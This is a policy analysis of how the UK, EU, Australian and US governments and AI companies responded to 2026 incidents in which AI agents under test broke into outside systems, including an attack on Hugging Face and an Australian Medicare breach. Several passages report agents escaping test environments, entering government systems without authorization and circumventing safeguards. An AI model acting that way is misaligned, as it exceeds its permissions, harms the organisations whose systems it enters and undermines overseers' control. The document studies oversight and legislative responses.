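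On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament, called for an AI bill. The plans the government announced a month later were not a direct reply to the committee and did not include a bill. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, describes small changes to existing legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asks whether the pledges go far enough.

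### What MPs heard on 13 October

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further than the other two and questioned the companies. It asked in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) whether firms would accept mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents, including deceptive behaviour and the circumvention of safeguards. All four companies sent a representative.

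The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels on one afternoon: four specialists, including Daniel Kokotajlo, then the companies, then officials. The committee arranged the session well, putting the evidence of former OpenAI and Anthropic employees to the companies soon after hearing it. No developer was present to respond at Hawley's hearing in Washington two weeks earlier.

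The companies sent policy executives, who are good at discussing legislation but may know little about an alert on 27 June. Most of the reported exchanges were about whether the law should compel developers to do more. Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said the rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind and Meta would not endorse a binding framework, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

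Duff Gordon cited OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that it was "not racing to the bottom", as LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reported. The decision is decent evidence that OpenAI sometimes acts on its own test results, but it also shows that the choice was OpenAI's. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told the same session that his staff do not approve or reject models and cannot stop a company from releasing one they consider dangerous.

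Booth-Smith said of Anthropic's "deployed models" that "we think they are safe". The word "deployed" is important because Anthropic's break-ins happened during tests, so MPs who wanted to know about them would have needed to ask about models under evaluation.

Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, may have given the most useful answer when she agreed that the whole UK regime was voluntary for the time being. Legislators had already suspected this, and they now had a government statement to quote.

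The committee did so, in effect, five weeks later. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including no legal power to obtain access to models and no mandatory incident reporting. It cites agents that escaped test environments and accessed government systems as reasons public trust had fallen. It also notes that firms in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most advanced models. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* adds that developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but that each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has met it.

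A British committee has taken evidence on the summer's incidents, mostly about the lessons for policy, but it did not reconstruct what any company knew or when. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a long-term inquiry that will examine how companies test models and report incidents, so later sessions may cover the incidents in more detail.

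The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has moved some way towards the committees' position. In November he read MPs parts of a letter from the institute, which warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he wants an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly, and that he is creating a cabinet committee on AI. The institute's technical advice evidently reaches the prime minister, which is a strength of the British system that does not depend on a statute.

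### Whether legal powers made a difference

| | Australia | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the inquiry | A break-in at a government website | New powers, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack | The Hugging Face attack and warnings from former employees |
| Power used | Requests to witnesses, a review by officials, a senator's request for documents | Requests for information, backed by fines | Letters and invitations |
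| Who answered | OpenAI's chief strategy officer and Anthropic's head of safeguards | Unclear | Policy executives from four developers, and officials |
| What the public learned | Dates of the breach and notification; at least five websites; over 100 organisations told | Very little | That the institute cannot block a release and the regime is voluntary |
| Result by early December | 18 recommendations accepted, bill planned for 2027 | None publicly known | A committee report calling for a bill |

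House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 10 August, roughly two weeks before the Commission's first requests, and needed no legal powers to do so. Onwurah's letter followed in early September. Legal powers may slow a regulator at the start, because it has to frame a request that will survive a challenge, while a politician can send a letter the same week.

Without the answers, it is impossible to say whether the Commission learned more. The best evidence that compulsion helps comes from California, where a subpoena led OpenAI to give a count of incidents that Casar's letter had not obtained. The Commission could have asked the same question under threat of a much larger fine, but there is no public sign of whether it did.

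Australia is a poor test of either approach because it found out from OpenAI. Its investigators could also examine Australia's own server without anyone's permission, and OpenAI was embarrassed enough to send a senior executive to Australia.

If OpenAI's answers to the European requests ever become public, the Medicare breach offers one way to judge those requests. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and Australia learned of it on 10 September. If the AI Office asked OpenAI in late August about past break-ins and received a full answer within two weeks, officials in Brussels may have known about the Medicare breach before anyone in Canberra did.

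## From inquiry to legislation and rules

By early December 2026, the summer's disclosures had led to letters, hearings, subpoenas and lawsuits, but Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. Members had introduced many bills, often presenting them as responses to the attack on Hugging Face, although several of the bills predated it.

### Alarms, patrols and disasters

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to oversee government agencies. It can inspect agencies routinely, which they called "police patrol" oversight. Or it can give citizens and interest groups ways to complain, then investigate when they do, which they called "fire alarm" oversight. They argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, which save them time and let them take credit for helping the people who complained.

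Oversight of AI has mostly depended on people noticing problems and raising them. In August 2026, for example, more than 50 public interest groups urged Congress to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to Tech Policy Press' *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). This approach fails when nobody notices the problem, as with the Medicare breach in Australia. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are closer to routine inspections, which don't depend on someone raising a problem first.

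The 1984 article was mainly a theoretical argument. Joel Aberbach, who surveyed committee staff and counted hearings for *Keeping a Watchful Eye* (1990), found that Congress did more routine monitoring than the theory suggests. The theory is also about agencies, which Congress creates and funds, so it may not apply well to private companies.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied attention in Congress and the press after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He called these focusing events, meaning sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Large disasters tended to attract attention, but what followed depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use the event.

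Congress, for example, had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade without passing a comprehensive law when the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, and the law would probably have taken much longer without the spill.

The Hugging Face attack fits Birkland's definition well. But no published study appears to have tested either idea on AI safety disclosures, and a convincing test would be difficult because there have been few large disclosures and AI became an election issue in the same months partly for other reasons. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, though many of them may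 have been thinking about electricity bills rather than AI agents escaping.

### What the dates can show

A disclosure led to a measure if nobody had proposed the measure before and its text addresses what the disclosure revealed. It helped an existing proposal if the proposal then gained votes, sponsors or stronger terms. It was only a talking point if supporters cited it but the measure's text and prospects stayed the same. Dates can show that a disclosure did not lead to a measure, but they can't show that it did, because a bill introduced after a disclosure may have been drafted months earlier.

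| Measure | First proposed | Disclosure said to have caused it | Status in early December 2026 | Likely effect of the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | None in particular | Vetoed in September 2024 | None |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | OpenAI employees' complaints of 2024, for the whistleblower rules | In force since January 2026 | Helped along, in part |
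| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | February 2025 | Hugging Face attack | Law since September 2026 | Helped along at most |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | September 2025 | None in particular | Pending | None visible |
| Illinois SB 315 | By May 2026 | None; signed before the July attack | Law | None |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | June 2026, as a draft | Hugging Face attack | Pending; Trahan is rewriting it | Decorated at first, later perhaps helped along |
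| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | By 21 July 2026 | Hugging Face attack | Pending | Decorated |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | 23 July 2026 | Hugging Face attack | Pending | Unclear |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | September 2026 | Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation | Pending | Probably started |
| Senate Commerce Committee talks | September 2026 | Summer incidents | No agreed bill | Probably helped along |
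| White House accord | September 2026 | Summer incidents | Signed, voluntary | Probably started |

#### The state laws

Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, proposed SB 1047 when there was no comparable incident to cite. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected, among other things, that the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

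*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported Wiener's view that the veto of SB 1047 was a mistake. Wiener has a point about incident reports, because SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of catastrophic harm. The attack would have been more likely to qualify under that definition than under SB 53, though not certain to.

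Early versions of SB 53 were largely about whistleblowers, and complaints by OpenAI employees in 2024 probably contributed to that focus. The transparency rules came more from the failed SB 1047 than from any incident, since Wiener added them in July 2025, after the expert report that Newsom had commissioned when he vetoed that bill.

California's two auditor bills were already 17 months old when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack may have helped them pass. OpenAI's support came too late to influence the legislature, which had already passed both. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that OpenAI endorsed four California bills on 9 September and that Newsom had signed two of them the day before.

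#### The federal bills

Federal interest was also growing before July. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) described the June executive order and the restrictions on Anthropic's models as an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight of frontier AI. Days after the order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, according to ArcaMax. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

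Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), but Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) traces the bill to the June draft. The bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside verifiers who could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

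The bill went from five co-sponsors to 11 by mid-November, but Trahan's rewrite is stronger evidence that the disclosures mattered. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The reporting changes fit what Congress learned over the summer, while the audits address a different concern.

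Senator Warner introduced his bill for testing models before release on the day of OpenAI's admission, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), so he cannot have drafted it in response. It is less clear whether the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, was a response. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) connected it to the attack, but two days is very little time to write a bill and find a sponsor from the other party.

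The Sanders and Casar bill is the most likely to have started with the disclosures. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the capacity to enter secured systems without authorization, which reads like a description of the attack. But campaigners had been calling for a ban since at least October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, organised a public statement. The disclosures more likely helped turn that demand into a bill than created the demand.

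The Senate Commerce Committee's talks changed direction more sharply. In September 2025, its chairman, Ted Cruz, proposed a framework that *September 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) presented as deregulation. A year later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators were discussing a federal power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm). The draft would also override state AI laws, a change companies had wanted long before the attack. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. In November, Cruz was still hoping for common ground in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI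 as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill, by comparison, would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release. The senators already had this proposal when the attack drew attention to the issue. Both then questioned OpenAI, and Hawley held a hearing about the attack. Even so, the bill does not appear to have had a committee vote.

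The White House accord moved much faster, probably because it is voluntary. Its main commitments, internal and external audits, also resemble what some of the companies were already proposing.

Some legislators changed their minds, which the dates of bills do not show. Eight members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047 in 2024, including Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. Peters is now a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, and Khanna co-sponsored the superintelligence ban. Either the incidents or their voters may have persuaded them.

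### Rules from agencies

None of these measures is an agency rule. To make a rule, a federal agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains its final version, which people can challenge in court. No federal agency appears to have proposed a binding rule on how developers test frontier models or report incidents, largely because no statute requires one to.

The Trump administration has used less formal methods. It briefed the leading companies on its framework for voluntary testing but has not published the framework. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for a copy. The June directive applied only to Anthropic, and the Super Intelligence Force does not appear to have used rulemaking for its October demand for immediate incident reports. These methods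 let officials act quickly, but outsiders cannot comment on requirements they have not seen.

The Commerce Department issued a binding interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers. No safety evaluation led to the rule. Lau and colleagues describe it as part of the dispute over Nvidia's sales to China.

### Companies that ask for regulation

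On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that no other major laboratory had yet asked for changes to the law.

Accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 differ. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates the company's opposition to 2024, before the bill existed. OpenAI did oppose SB 1047 that year. Constantin says it also opposed SB 53, while Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* says it ultimately endorsed the law.

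The change OpenAI requested would have applied to the Hugging Face attack, so it would have bound OpenAI itself in July. It probably would not have applied to the agents' posts on the German wiki, which had little confidential information to compromise. OpenAI made the request ten days before the legislature's session ended, which left almost no time to pass the change in 2026.

On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress to require testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) also proposed that companies give "prompt written notice" to anyone whose systems their models enter without authorization. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach the next day.

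Much of the September programme predated the disclosure. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) had already supported audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection on 15 July, six days before OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. He also warned states against "policy creep". By September he was backing state bills that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse, attributing the change to the recent jump in capabilities. The programme's provisions for notifying victims and monitoring misaligned behaviour look most like responses to the summer's events.

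#### Evidence or self-interest

On a favourable reading, OpenAI learned from a serious failure. It proposed specific duties that would have applied to that failure, and it acknowledged changing its position. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also the company most supportive of the Senate Commerce talks, although the draft that Stan described included a power to block models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that under OpenAI's own June blueprint, the government evaluator could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

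The less favourable reading is that OpenAI wanted rules it could accept. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the company asked the White House to protect AI companies from state rules. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) observed that the leading companies had moved from asking for regulation to talking about beating China. When federal legislation stalled, Lehane turned to what he calls "reverse federalism", persuading enough states to pass similar laws that they become a national standard. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) described this in May as a backup plan. The Senate talks also offered OpenAI a chance to have state laws overridden, which it had long wanted. Gold and Wu report that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result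 would let the industry police itself.

Both readings are probably partly right. OpenAI's preference for one national standard long predates the attack, but the attack prompted some of what it now wants in that standard. A better test will come when Congress considers a bill that OpenAI dislikes in some important respect.

Anthropic's record is more consistent. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This was after his company had released Mythos but before the Hugging Face attack or any of the summer's disclosures. The company turned its proposals into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and outlined five principles for legislation:

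- risk assessments, including for training and internal use
- mandatory testing and auditing
- outside evaluators inside companies, with access similar to an employee's
- limits on using new models to build their successors, with a wait of 60 to 90 days
- a power to stop training or use when a model's abilities outrun its safeguards.

The draft bill put much tighter limits on that last power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a near-term risk of harm as large as SB 53's catastrophic risks. None of the incidents disclosed so far caused harm on that scale. The draft would also override some state laws, whereas the essay calls for a federal minimum that states may exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση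 μοντέλων* (2026). Either Anthropic changed its view during November or the essay avoids compromises that a bill has to make.

Amodei can point out that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay he called very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders cannot check what the schedule would otherwise have been. Anthropic also plans to test a wait of only 14 days before using a new model in research on its successors, far shorter than the wait it wants Congress to impose on everyone. The difference is reasonable if waiting alone would only make a company fall behind, but it also means Anthropic is asking its competitors to slow down more than it has itself.

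He also has a financial interest in how investors and regulators see Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that the shares rose more than 10% on the day of the essay. The shares were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is weak evidence that investors expected regulation to help the company.

Amodei's proposals drew criticism from both sides. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*, that they had received a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Casar thought them too weak and wrote, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

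### The case against legislating from incidents

An incident that attracts attention may be a poor guide to the risks that matter most. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a single hacking test, and if Congress learned about AI mainly from this event, it might write good rules for such tests and neglect biological weapons. This is a good objection to detailed technical rules, but it matters less for a duty to report, because legislators only need to know that such events happen and that companies can take months to disclose them.

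A related worry is that legislators will write rules to prevent the last failure. The Oil Pollution Act contains an extreme example. The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, and the act banned from the sound any tanker that had spilled more than a million gallons since two days before that accident. The act also set general rules on liability and spill planning, so a law can respond to one accident without being limited to it.

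An essay in Lawfare argues that early laws about a specific technology tend to be brittle. It gives the example of laws that cover models above a threshold of computing power, which many more models than legislators intended will soon pass. To reduce this problem, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest that regulators begin with broad principles and close supervision, then write more specific rules as they learn what works. This approach requires a regulator with expert staff, which the United States does not yet have for frontier AI.

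Neither waiting for better evidence nor acting before an incident guarantees better rules. California wrote SB 53 without a major incident to learn from, and its definitions apparently did not cover the first one. Most of the bills in the table also predate the attack, so the danger of fitting rules too closely to it applies mainly to later amendments, such as OpenAI's narrow wording for SB 53.

President Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American companies and let China catch up. The strength of this argument depends on the rule. Notifying a hacked company would take someone a few hours, while a developer could lose much of its lead if it had to wait 60 to 90 days between models. Amodei's answer is to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that American companies have time to be careful. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that he also wants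 an agreement with China on testing and on limits to self-improvement. These aims may conflict, because China has less reason to sign an agreement with a country that is trying to hold back its AI industry. But China might also offer more in exchange for chips if it can't buy them.

### The position in December 2026

Congress has a long record of not acting. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion on AI over three years, and that Congress did little to follow up. The AI provisions most likely to pass before the pending bills expire on 3 January are measures on chip exports, which members want to attach to the annual defence bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both support these measures.

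Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will have enough votes to pass a bill in the House, but will be four short of the 60 normally needed to end debate in the Senate and well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. They will need some Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. Trahan may go ahead with the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed whether to override any state laws.

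Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles in October in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). According to Crowell & Moring's summary, developers would have to report promptly when they lose control of autonomous agents or when critical safeguards fail. The summary doesn't mention SB 53's requirement that someone be hurt, so her framework would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack.

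In November, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on its response. This resembles what McCubbins and Schwartz call fire-alarm oversight, in which Congress responds to problems that others report, but a caucus has no power to compel anyone to report them. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, joins the House in January and wants companies to face federal fines if they violate independently verified safety standards.
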